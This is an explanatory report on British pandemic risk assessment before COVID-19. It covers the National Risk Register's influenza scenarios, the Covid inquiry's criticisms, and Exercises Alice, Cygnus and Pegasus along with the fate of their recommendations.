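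Hine was more worried about complacency. UPI (2010) reported her saying that "it is a bit like childbirth – when it's all over, you forget" how difficult it was. The pandemic was mild, which left much of the plan untested. About 10% of hospital patients with swine flu needed critical care, against the 25% that planners had assumed, and far fewer people fell ill than they had assumed. Britain came out of 2009 with a favourable review and a large stock of influenza drugs, so false confidence is a more plausible after-effect there than disbelief.

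The claim is stronger for France, where many people blame the ridicule of Bachelot for the later decline of the mask stockpile. The US government also failed to replace the masks it handed out in 2009. But budgets were tight in both countries after the financial crisis, so the effect of the alarm is hard to isolate.

The evidence on the public is somewhat better. In France, influenza vaccination among groups eligible for free vaccines fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% a year later. Resentment over the campaign may have contributed, but so may reports from Sweden and Finland in August 2010 that linked one of the pandemic vaccines to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder.

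Weather warnings are easier to study because they are much more frequent. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found little such effect in the Carolinas, where an unnecessary evacuation for one hurricane in 1996 did not much affect whether residents left for another two months later. Pandemic alarms can be decades apart, so neither result applies easily to them. The evidence as a whole supports some loss of public trust, particularly in vaccines, but not a general collapse in official preparation.

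### Why a sound warning usually looks wrong

If a risk really is 20%, four times out of five nothing will happen, and each time the forecaster will look wrong despite having given the right number. It takes many warnings to tell a good forecaster from an alarmist. The table compares a forecaster whose 20% warnings are accurate with one who says 20% when the true risk is 5%.

| Independent warnings of a 20% risk | Chance that none comes true if the risk is 20% | Chance that none comes true if the risk is 5% |
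|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

Few officials will hear ten serious pandemic alarms in a career. One or two false alarms give them very little evidence about whether to believe the next one, though voters may already have decided whether they will.

Whether to act on a pandemic warning depends on how many people the pandemic could kill as well as how likely it is. Suppose the 1976 vaccine caused 20 deaths and the chance of a pandemic was 2%. The expected number of lives saved would have equalled the number lost if vaccination could have prevented 1,000 deaths in a pandemic (20 ÷ 0.02). The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, so the low odds alone do not show that the programme was foolish. The better argument against it is that the government could have stored the vaccine and waited.

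False alarms are also easy to overlook after a disaster. In 2020 people searched old reports for warnings of COVID-19 and found plenty, all of which now looked correct. Such a search would miss Sencer's memo. A fairer count would add Fort Dix, the fear of an H5N1 pandemic from late 2003, and the worst-case figures of 2009 to the COVID-19 warnings. One alarm in four would then have preceded a catastrophe, which would be a good record for warnings of a 20% risk. The fraction is very rough, because it changes with each outbreak added and the H5N1 threat remains. A warning can also look false because people acted on it in time and contained the disease.

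The alarms of 1976 and 2009 were about particular viruses. A risk register's estimate that some pandemic has a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years is even harder to discredit, because the most likely outcome is five years without one. It is also harder to use, because it doesn't show when to move from storing vaccine to injecting it. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended that advisers put numbers on their judgments or at least state in advance what evidence would change their advice. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to give the president a number. If Ford had known that most of the advisers put the risk at 20% or less, he could have asked what to do about a risk of that size, and a winter without swine flu would not have proved them wrong.

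## The UK National Risk Register and its focus on influenza

In every edition of the National Risk Register from 2008 to 2017, British officials ranked pandemic influenza above all other natural hazards and accidents. They also covered new infectious diseases, usually giving SARS as the example, and in 2015 and 2017 they estimated that one might kill about 100 people in the UK. COVID-19, a new infectious disease caused by a close relative of the SARS virus, killed more than 225,000 people there.

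### From the classified assessment to the public register

The Cabinet Office wrote the first National Risk Assessment, the classified list of domestic emergencies, in 2005. It revised the list every year until 2014 and once more in 2016. The public version, the National Risk Register, first appeared in 2008. Gus O'Donnell, who was the country's most senior civil servant at the time, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had spent some time making sure the government developed a register. He described SARS and swine flu as "relatively minor problems".

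According to the Cabinet Office's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a senior official in the department that owns a risk signs off its scenario and scores, the government's chief scientific adviser then checks the science, and ministers agree the whole assessment. For the public edition, officials leave out some risks for national security reasons and gather the others into broad groups. The Cabinet Office's 2010 matrix showed only the relative positions of these groups, so readers could see that pandemic disease was the highest risk, but not how likely officials thought it was.

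Officials also give planners a set of planning assumptions. For each kind of harm, such as deaths, they find the risk that would cause the most and ask planners to prepare for that amount, whatever the cause. In 2016 and 2019 the figure for deaths was based on an influenza pandemic. This helps explain why officials thought one pandemic scenario was enough, since a country that could cope with the deaths from severe influenza could presumably cope with fewer deaths from something else.

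Influenza did not fit the scoring system well. In 2009 the standard method gave it an impact of 4 out of 5, partly because a pandemic scored zero for evacuation, communications and the environment. Officials and experts raised the score to 5, arguing that the pandemic's other effects were "off the scale". They made no such exception for any other risk.

The table follows both entries through the public editions. The 2015 figures come from the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015). The last column gives influenza's rating in a classified assessment from the same year or shortly before.

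| Public edition | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease | Classified rating of influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Highest impact of any risk on the matrix | Could arrive from abroad; SARS is the example | 2008: impact very high |
| 2010 | Highest risk; 50,000 to 750,000 UK deaths | Low likelihood; could match Toronto's SARS outbreak | 2010: impact very high |
| 2012 | Most significant civil emergency | First separate entry | 2011: impact very high |
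| 2013 | Most significant civil emergency | New coronavirus infections call for vigilance | 2013: impact 5 out of 5 |
| 2015 | 20,000 to 750,000 UK deaths | About 2,000 infected and 100 dead | 2014: impact 5, likelihood 4 |
| 2017 | 20,000 to 750,000 UK deaths | Several thousand ill and up to 100 dead; now in the same likelihood category as influenza | 2016: impact catastrophic, likelihood high |

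Influenza had a likelihood score of 4 in the 2014 sheet published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) and a score of 3 in 2019. Officials had also shortened the period the score covered from five years to two, so they may not have thought a pandemic had become less likely. At the 3% a year in Matt Hancock's briefing, the chance of a pandemic is about 14% over five years and 6% over two.

Spending reflected the registers' focus on influenza. The government kept its contracts for pandemic vaccine, and in 2012 it still held enough antivirals for half the population, although the stockpile had shrunk since swine flu. For emerging diseases, the measures listed in the registers were surveillance, laboratories, travel advice and a plan for SARS.

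### 820,000 deaths or 200

Before COVID-19, the classified assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in people. Hallett compares the two as they stood in three different years. "Casualties" here means people who fall ill but survive.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
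| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million casualties | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

In the 2019 scenarios, influenza was 4,100 times as deadly as the emerging disease. Officials gave both the same likelihood, 3 out of 5, and rated the emerging disease an amber risk instead of a red one only because they expected it to do less harm.

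The health department based the scenario's low death toll on SARS. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of experts that advises the department, called an outbreak of a new respiratory infection "likely" but declined to estimate its impact, so the department used data from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. In its scenario, travellers brought the disease home and infected their families, close contacts and hospital staff. The Cabinet Office's 2010 register had already used Toronto's outbreak as the model. SARS infected 251 people there, in two waves over several months. The disease killed 9.6% of its patients worldwide. At that rate, 2,000 cases would lead to 192 deaths, close to the 200 in the scenario.

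In the 2013 assessment, officials assumed that a new disease could spread rapidly before anyone identified the first case, and that there would be no vaccine and perhaps no effective treatment. These assumptions describe COVID-19 fairly well, but officials still estimated no more than 200 deaths. They seem to have used separate lines of reasoning for the characteristics of the disease and the size of the outbreak.

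The two death tolls also rest on opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario leaves out any benefit from countermeasures, because officials could not predict how well they would work. In the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, basic contact tracing brings a coronavirus outbreak under control, although the same entry describes an airborne infection that makes contact tracing difficult. Comparing the two tolls therefore made coronaviruses look much safer than the evidence justified.

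This arrangement did not provide for a coronavirus pandemic. Pandemic planners prepared for influenza, for which mass contact tracing seemed of little use. Specialists in dangerous infections such as MERS did test, trace and isolate, but only for small numbers of patients. Hallett found that the two programmes ran separately and that the assessments never considered an emerging disease on the scale of a pandemic. Considering one would have raised the question of how many people the country could test and trace each day.

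### The inquiry's five criticisms

Hallett's report of July 2024 identifies five flaws in the UK's risk assessments:

- Officials relied too much on one pandemic scenario, influenza, and on how likely it was.
- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease, with little thought of preventing its spread.
- They neglected the ways in which one emergency, or the response to it, can cause others.
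- They took too little account of long-term problems, such as poor health and poverty, that leave some people more vulnerable.
- They did not connect the assessment with the equipment, skills and staff the country would need.

The evidence on how the assessment was used for prevention is particularly good because it dates from before the pandemic. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for prevention. He raised the point twice more with officials in 2014, and later told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that helping people make decisions about prevention was admirable, but did not want this to make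 the document less agile.

Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, warned in July 2019 that the method did not show well enough how one risk could amplify another. Katharine Hammond of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat agreed to look into it, six months before COVID-19 arrived. The most expensive knock-on effects came partly from the response. The UK's GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, and in 2022 a government board attributed part of the fall to lockdown. The board acknowledged that officials still had no full risk assessment for such measures.

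Clare Bambra, one of the inquiry's expert witnesses, reviewed 40 official documents and found no common definition of vulnerable people. Officials also paid little attention to local differences. For its 2018 risk assessment, the Scottish Government largely replaced the UK's population figures with Scotland's, and Wales had no national register. These failings would have mattered just as much in an influenza pandemic, so they do not help explain why officials overlooked coronaviruses.

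The fifth flaw is that officials treated the 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario as a fixed property of the virus. Hallett wants them to work out which capabilities a risk calls for, and then recalculate the risk in light of the capabilities they have. A virus is less dangerous to a country that can test and trace on a large scale. If officials had worked this way, they could have asked how far each extra laboratory or tracing team would reduce the number of deaths.

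### The 2011 strategy

In January 2020 the UK's only pandemic strategy was the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which the Department of Health had published in 2011 and all four nations had adopted. It assumed that nobody could contain a new virus in its country of origin or on its arrival in the UK, and that local restrictions would have little effect on the national epidemic. The government would therefore encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life while taking basic precautions, and would use legal compulsion only as a last resort.

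Epidemiologists distinguish mitigation, which slows an epidemic and lowers its peak, from suppression, which aims to cut transmission enough to shrink the epidemic. Mitigation helps hospitals cope, though a similar number of people may eventually catch the disease. The strategy described the effects of mitigation as uncertain and left out suppression. The omission was easier to justify for influenza than for a slower virus with no drug or vaccine.

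Officials believed the strategy would also work for other respiratory diseases, including SARS, an assumption they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that this assumption "did not work out well in practice". Officials noted in November 2018 and again a year later that the strategy needed a "refresh", but Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said this would have meant only minor changes.

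When COVID-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it. Woolhouse described lockdown as improvised, with no guidelines for when to impose it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a lockdown either. George Osborne, the chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said he knew of no western finance ministry that had planned for asking an entire population to stay at home for months.

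Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, called the strategy "woefully inadequate". He thought its failure to consider stopping a pandemic was a much bigger mistake than its choice of virus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, since he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months. He also confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had been the junior minister for the National Risk Register in 2015 and 2016, although he said a more senior minister, Oliver Letwin, led the work in practice. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him about the doctrine. Whitty "half" agreed, because he thought a country also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

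He was probably right that failing to plan to slow the virus was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. Serious plans to slow an influenza virus would have given the country methods it could use against COVID-19. A coronavirus strategy that aimed only to manage the dead and dying would have been little better than the existing influenza strategy.

### The SARS plan

From 2008 the public registers stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. In 2010 the Cabinet Office wrote that the plan would be the basis for dealing with SARS if it returned. By 2015 the government was also describing its SARS and influenza plans as the basis for dealing with any emerging infectious disease.

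The inquiry asked for the SARS plan several times but never received it. Hallett was not satisfied that any national plan for SARS, MERS or a similar disease had ever existed, and called the registers' statements an apparent "false assurance". The inquiry did receive two narrower interim plans. The first, from December 2003, was for the Health Protection Agency, which then handled infectious disease. The second, from 2014, was for MERS, and the agency's successor, Public Health England, had marked it for internal use only.

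Officials may have written the plan even though nobody can find it 20 years later. The agency intended its 2003 plan to be used alongside SARS plans from the health departments and the NHS, so its staff at least expected those to exist. Whether officials lost the plan or never wrote it makes little practical difference, because nobody could use it in an outbreak. Successive editions kept citing it, apparently without anyone checking that it existed.

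### The case for the officials

Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is. Given the historical record, influenza was the right choice if officials could prepare for only one kind of pandemic. The Cabinet Office told the inquiry that many of the consequences it had planned for, including mass illness, disruption to schools and pressure on the NHS, were common to influenza and COVID-19.

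Besides citing her secretariat's lack of capacity for several pandemic scenarios, Hammond argued that a good system identifies the capabilities a country needs and adapts them quickly as events unfold. This is sensible, and several of the scientists who gave evidence also preferred flexible capabilities to a separate plan for each disease. However, the UK did not have the capability it most needed, large-scale testing and tracing. A second scenario would have revealed this with little extra work, since the only change needed was to assume a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza. The secretariat needed enough staff to examine both versions of the country's highest risk.

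Hancock, the health department and the Government Office for Science called COVID-19 a black swan, an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects the term because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. David Alexander and Bruce Mann, the inquiry's experts on resilience, said that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. Letwin said only that surprises will occur however much a government plans.

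The COVID-19 pandemic is hard to call unforeseeable, because the government's own assessment included a smaller version of it. Officials have a better argument that they could not have expected one so large. According to the Cabinet Office, expert advice in 2019 was that coronaviruses were less likely than influenza to cause a pandemic, because of their mortality rate and transmissibility. This described SARS and MERS reasonably well. But four other coronaviruses were already circulating worldwide as causes of the common cold, so scientists knew that members of the family could spread very easily. Nobody could have said in 2019 that a virus would combine that ability with some of the severity of SARS, but the possibility was plausible enough to deserve a scenario. Hallett calls the lack of one a "fundamental error" by the health department and the secretariat.

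### Was the register right?

An influenza pandemic began within a year of the first register, but it killed 457 people in the UK, not 750,000. No other influenza pandemic occurred before COVID-19. If the chance of an influenza pandemic is 18% to 22% every five years, the chance of a decade without one is 61% to 67%, so the lack of another does not show that officials overestimated the risk.

The register was better as a warning of a pandemic of any kind. The UK's 225,668 deaths from COVID-19 are well within the range of 20,000 to 750,000 that officials gave for influenza in 2015 and 2017, although that range was very wide. They are more than 1,100 times the 200 deaths in the scenario meant to cover coronaviruses. Lockdowns and vaccines reduced the toll, so an uncontrolled epidemic would have been closer still to the influenza scenario. Planners who used the influenza scenario for any pandemic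 would have had a reasonable idea of the scale of COVID-19, whereas the coronavirus entry would have led them to prepare only for a few months of disruption on some hospital wards.

The register was much more useful to planners than the American intelligence outlooks of the same years because it included a named disease, an estimated number of deaths and a responsible department. The government bought drugs and signed vaccine contracts on that basis. But because the warning was about influenza, much of the money went on influenza drugs, which don't work against coronaviruses. A vaguer warning might have led the government to buy more adaptable supplies, or to buy nothing.

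### What changed after 2020

In a review delivered to the Cabinet Office in September 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended writing a range of scenarios for each risk. Officials made the pandemic scenario more general in the classified assessment of 2022, and the public version followed in August 2023. Walters (2023) reported in *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic* a worst case of about 840,000 deaths and a 25% chance of a pandemic over five years, apparently using the top of the register's 5–25% band.

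The Cabinet Office's version from 2024 covers any respiratory pathogen, known or unknown, and does not assume a particular route of transmission. In it, 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% of cases die. Officials had used the same two percentages for influenza in 2011. They had also assumed then that half the population would fall ill, and with 67 million people the arithmetic gives:

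- 67 million × 50% × 2.5% = 837,500 deaths

The new scenario thus largely repeats the old influenza scenario without naming influenza. This is an improvement, because planners can no longer assume that a coronavirus outbreak will stop at 200 deaths. But it is still a single scenario with one level of severity, and it leaves out the effect of any countermeasures. UKHSA's separate scenarios for influenza and coronaviruses provide some of the missing variety.

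In its January 2025 response to Hallett, the UK government pointed to a single cabinet committee for resilience, a reorganised Cabinet Office and a new Head of Resilience. Hallett had already dismissed the new post as part of an old job under another name. She had also criticised the government's resilience plans for their lack of detail, urgency and money. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Cabinet Office's crisis unit, had told her inquiry that there was no new money and "there might be less".

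The 2026 register partly addresses her other criticisms. It lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and departments now have to show how long-term problems could make sudden emergencies worse. Outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola still have their own entry. The pandemic entry (catastrophic impact, 5–25% likelihood) now includes Disease X, the kind of threat that both old scenarios left out.

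## Exercises Alice and Cygnus and what became of their lessons

In 2016 British officials rehearsed their response to both kinds of outbreak listed in their classified risk assessment. They spent a day in February on MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, and three days in October on an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Participants found serious gaps in the country's plans both times, and officials still had not finished much of the work meant to close them when COVID-19 arrived in January 2020.

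### Exercise Alice

Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, commissioned Alice because of the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea. Davies (2016) wrote in her invitation that she wanted to explore how the health system would respond to an outbreak with a number of patients needing treatment. Thirty-two people from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England, then the national public health agency, took part in Westminster on 15 February. The attendance list includes Chris Whitty, who had succeeded Davies by the time of COVID-19.

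Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a scenario in which sixty pilgrims return from Saudi Arabia, apparently healthy. Ten days later, three of them go to three different hospitals with what looks like influenza. Two have already been to a large gathering at a mosque. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts, or 13 for every patient.

The most heated discussion was about quarantine, and participants left the question unresolved. Some thought forcing people to isolate was impractical and legally risky, and suggested asking them to stay at home with daily calls from health staff. Others raised the use of hotels, as in South Korea, and wanted to know what had happened to the roughly 17,000 people quarantined there. Nobody could say what to do with a contact who had no symptoms but needed regular dialysis. Participants also noted that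 Public Health England had no systematic way to take samples from people outside hospital, and that the public might distrust official messages because they remembered swine flu as an overreaction.

The exercise produced 12 actions, including a procedure for antibody tests with a plan to expand capacity, a live database of contacts, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a plan comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. An appendix lists the actions beside a blank column for who was to carry them out. Hallett found that the health department, which was responsible for filling in the column, never did so.

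Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, accepted at the inquiry that officials had not completed all the actions. The South Korea paper and the quarantine plan were among the unfinished ones. In December 2021 someone asked for the title and date of every document the actions had produced. The reply, the UK Health Security Agency's *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), describes four of the 12 actions, including a training video on protective equipment, as outside Public Health England's remit. On South Korea, the agency named no paper but said that screening at ports had proved to be of little use and that staff had successfully managed a MERS patient who arrived in August 2018.

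The reply is evidence that Public Health England had working procedures for MERS, including a laboratory test, a definition of a close contact and advice for people under observation. But handling one imported patient is a much easier test of those procedures than handling 50. The point about remit is also weaker than it looks, because nobody had assigned the actions from Alice, so each of the three organisations that took part could assume that an awkward one belonged to another.

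The health department conceded in September 2020 that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have enabled it to start building testing systems earlier, although a briefing paper on South Korea would not in itself have provided any laboratories. The department had also begun a separate project on quarantine in East Asia but put it on hold to save staff time, and it was still on hold in 2020.

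### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 participants from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health services and six prisons. Eight local resilience forums, in which councils, emergency services and the NHS plan together for emergencies, also took part. Officials began planning the exercise in 2014 but postponed it because of Ebola, and it ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), most people worked from their usual offices and kept in touch by email and telephone. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

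The exercise was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it. The organisers chose this stage to test whether hospitals, care services and mortuaries could cope near the peak.

Public Health England concluded that the command structure was sound but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans. Some organisations named in the government's 2011 influenza strategy no longer existed, and some participants had no written procedures and relied on colleagues who remembered the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could support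 them. During the exercise, participants considered mass burials and the rationing of hospital treatment with little thought for how the public would react. The agency's report contains 22 detailed lessons.

### What neither exercise tested

Cygnus was set too late in its imagined pandemic to test whether the country could stop the virus or slow its early spread. Alice did cover contact tracing and quarantine, but only for 50 patients. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations before 2020 dealt with a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown. Hallett criticises officials for never considering the two exercises together and asking how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. They had little reason to ask, because influenza was the only pandemic scenario in the risk assessment.

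Travel was another gap. In an internal review of June 2020, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, officials noted that Cygnus had assumed British people abroad would want to come home only for medical care. In the exercise, "repatriation" meant bringing back bodies. Nobody had assessed how a pandemic would affect borders and flights.

Local and social effects also got little attention. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, the inquiry's experts on health inequality, examined papers from 12 exercises, including Alice and Cygnus, and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

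Starting the exercise in week seven was a sensible way to test the health service under extreme pressure. The mistake was not running a companion exercise on the first six weeks. The need for one had been evident since June 2003, when participants in an exercise called Shipshape, held after the first British case of SARS, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border health, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes.

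### The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board

Cygnus did reach the top of government. In February 2017 Theresa May, the prime minister, discussed pandemic influenza with the ministerial subcommittee responsible for civil emergencies. The ministers agreed that the government should:

- consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home to slow the virus
- plan for pandemics with a variety of characteristics
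- look at more radical ways of controlling transmission

These ideas went beyond the lessons of Cygnus, and all of them would have been useful against COVID-19. However, Hallett found that nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic.

In March 2017 the government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department as joint chairs. Its work plan covered hospital treatment, social care, excess deaths, staff absence, draft legislation, communications and local planning, but none of the ministers' three ideas. Emma Reed, a health department official, later told the inquiry that she knew of no conversations about planning for self-isolation, border closures or mass quarantine, according to NHS Providers' *Covid 19 public inquiry module 1 week 3*.

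The board soon fell behind:

- **August 2017:** Katharine Hammond of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat warned that the programme lacked resources, mainly because the health department was under pressure.
- **Early 2018:** The deadline for finishing everything passed.
- **April 2018:** Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, and David Lidington, the Cabinet Office minister, told colleagues that "a lot has been achieved" but that there was more to do. They set out another year of work.
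- **November 2018:** The board met, and then did not meet again for a year.
- **November 2019:** Officials recognised that they needed to "re-invigorate" the board.
- **23 January 2020:** The board met again, after COVID-19 had begun to spread in China.

The ministerial subcommittee that had ordered the work never met after February 2017, so it could not ask why the work was late. Matt Hancock replaced Hunt in July 2018, almost a year after Hammond's warning about resources. He told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him, because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

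### Operation Yellowhammer

Operation Yellowhammer was the government's planning for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. In November 2018 Hammond told the board that this work had grown considerably and would continue. The chair reminded members that prioritising one thing should not mean neglecting the rest. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused everything except its no-deal preparations and "a small number of essential activities".

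Other parts of the UK also lost time. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, because officials were unavailable or busy with Yellowhammer. In Northern Ireland, officials stopped updating guidance on how hospitals and social care should expand in a pandemic, and had not resumed by January 2020. An internal email there in November 2019 described the state of civil emergency planning as "dire", though it attributed this to years of underinvestment. Welsh officials seem to have waited for the UK government to revise the 2011 strategy first.

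Brexit explains only part of the delay. The board had been short of resources since 2017 and had missed its deadline months before the secretariat dropped its other work. Hallett concludes that it would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer. But an extra year of work in 2019 could have produced at least some of the missing guidance, particularly for social care, where officials already had a draft.

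Ministers replied that Yellowhammer had helped. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that it had made the UK "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, who was in charge of no-deal planning, agreed. The government had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. According to the internal review of June 2020, departments had also become better at moving staff in an emergency.

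These benefits were probably real. They would have helped with any emergency that disrupted trade or required many administrators quickly, but they did not include a laboratory network, a plan for care homes or any idea of when to impose a lockdown. Hallett accepts that there were benefits, but objects to a system that could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another.

### "Acted on" but not finished

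Hancock (2020) told Parliament on 20 October that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus and had "acted on each". Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* (2020) says more softly that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". In the internal review four months earlier, officials had counted eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as ongoing.

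Both accounts can be accurate, because a department has acted on a recommendation as soon as it starts work on it. Jo Churchill, a junior health minister, gave a clearer answer in July when she said that the lessons had become part of "an ongoing programme of work" (*Exercise Cygnus*, Churchill, 2020). Someone told only that the government had acted on each recommendation could easily have assumed that the work was done.

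The table gives some examples from the internal review. Officials sometimes split one lesson into several tasks and gave each a separate status.

| What the lesson called for | Status in June 2020 | What officials had to show for it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements for hospitals to expand in a worst case | Complete | Unpublished briefing papers; in November 2019 the NHS was still writing guidance for its staff |
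| Ways to expand social care | Partly complete, partly paused | A policy paper, a draft strategy for community care, and advice sent to council directors in 2018 |
| A study of how school closures would affect society | Ongoing | A clause in a draft bill that would allow the government to close schools |
| Enough capacity to manage excess deaths | Ongoing | A draft framework, and a warning that some areas were probably well below what they would need |
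| A strategy for using antiviral drugs | Ongoing | A stockpile and plans that officials kept under review |
| Plans for communicating with the public | Paused | A draft strategy agreed in May 2018 |
| Updated pandemic plans and guidance | Paused | Some revised procedures; the 2011 strategy was unchanged |

The count of 14 is rough. It includes the antiviral strategy, which officials called ongoing mainly because they could not settle it until they knew which strain they faced. But they counted hospital expansion as complete even though the staff guidance did not exist. They also marked regular meetings between the four nations' health ministers as complete, partly because those meetings were taking place during COVID-19. Hallett treats planning to expand health and social care as unfinished. This is the fairer reading because a hospital manager cannot use a briefing paper that only senior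 officials have seen.

Some of the work proved useful, most of all a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020 and saved time when ministers needed emergency powers. The department set up a group to advise on ethical questions such as who should get scarce treatment. It also widened three standby research contracts to cover diseases other than influenza, and in 2020 used one to study how the public responded to government messages.

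The most serious failure was in social care. Participants in Cygnus had warned about social care and the board had put it in its work plan, but officials had paused much of the work before COVID-19 arrived. The inquiry found in a later report that poor planning by local government had contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care (Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*). Councils share the blame, but they had been waiting for national guidance and most had never seen the Cygnus report.

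### The fight over the reports

Public Health England finished the Cygnus report in July 2017 and shared it with participants. It also meant to post a shorter version on a secure website for emergency planners. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the report only in 2020, as a result of another organisation's legal action. Private care home companies and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from it either. The Local Government Association did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. Mark Lloyd, its chief executive, told the inquiry that knowing quarantine might be important "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

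In spring 2020 journalists, members of Parliament and campaigners demanded the Cygnus report, and the government refused to release it. *The Sun* ran a story based on a leaked copy on 28 April, and *The Guardian* put the full report online on 7 May. A week later, in *Future handling of the report into Exercise Cygnus*, health department official Dodds (2020) advised Hancock to publish the report. Lawyers estimated a 50% to 70% chance that a tribunal would overturn a refusal.

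Dodds also set out the case for secrecy. Officials need to speak frankly about failures, and may hold back if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. Publishing one report would create pressure to publish others, including some about terrorism or other attacks. During a pandemic, a document about extreme measures for a different disease might also frighten or confuse people.

The argument about frankness has some merit, but officials could protect individuals by removing their names, as they eventually did. Fear of alarming the public made little sense once a newspaper had put the report on its website. Dodds told Hancock that there were "no major gaps" in carrying out the lessons, but admitted that the 2011 strategy was still out of date and that officials had postponed some projects. Dodds's claim is much harder to defend than Hancock's later statement that the government had acted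 on every lesson.

On 29 May Churchill told Parliament that advice based on a fictional influenza pandemic was "not suitable for publication". In a parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the department later said it had been cautious because publication might have harmed the response to COVID-19. The department released the report on 20 October.

Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor who had campaigned for the release of the Cygnus report, complained with the journalist Tommy Greene that the published report was identical to the leaked one and that the full findings were spread across numerous other documents, according to Mondaq's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus report* (2020). Qureshi also obtained details of Alice through a freedom of information request. Public Health England had at first refused on grounds of national security, according to City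 AM's *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*. The Alice report is mostly about protective clothing, laboratory tests and how to define a close contact, so it is hard to see how releasing it would have threatened national security.

Secrecy kept the Cygnus findings from people with a reason to complain. A care home company that had read about the hospitals' plans in 2017, for example, could have asked who would supply its staff with masks. But secrecy did not cause the delays, since the officials and ministers responsible for the work had the report all along.

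### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Exercise Pegasus took place in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history and planned for every department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums to take part. The health department led the exercise and the UK Health Security Agency helped run it.

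The three main days covered different stages of a pandemic: emergence on 18 September, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. The invented disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. A minister explained in a later statement, also on Parallel Parliament (2025), that viruses of this group usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The design corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and making participants deal with it from the beginning.

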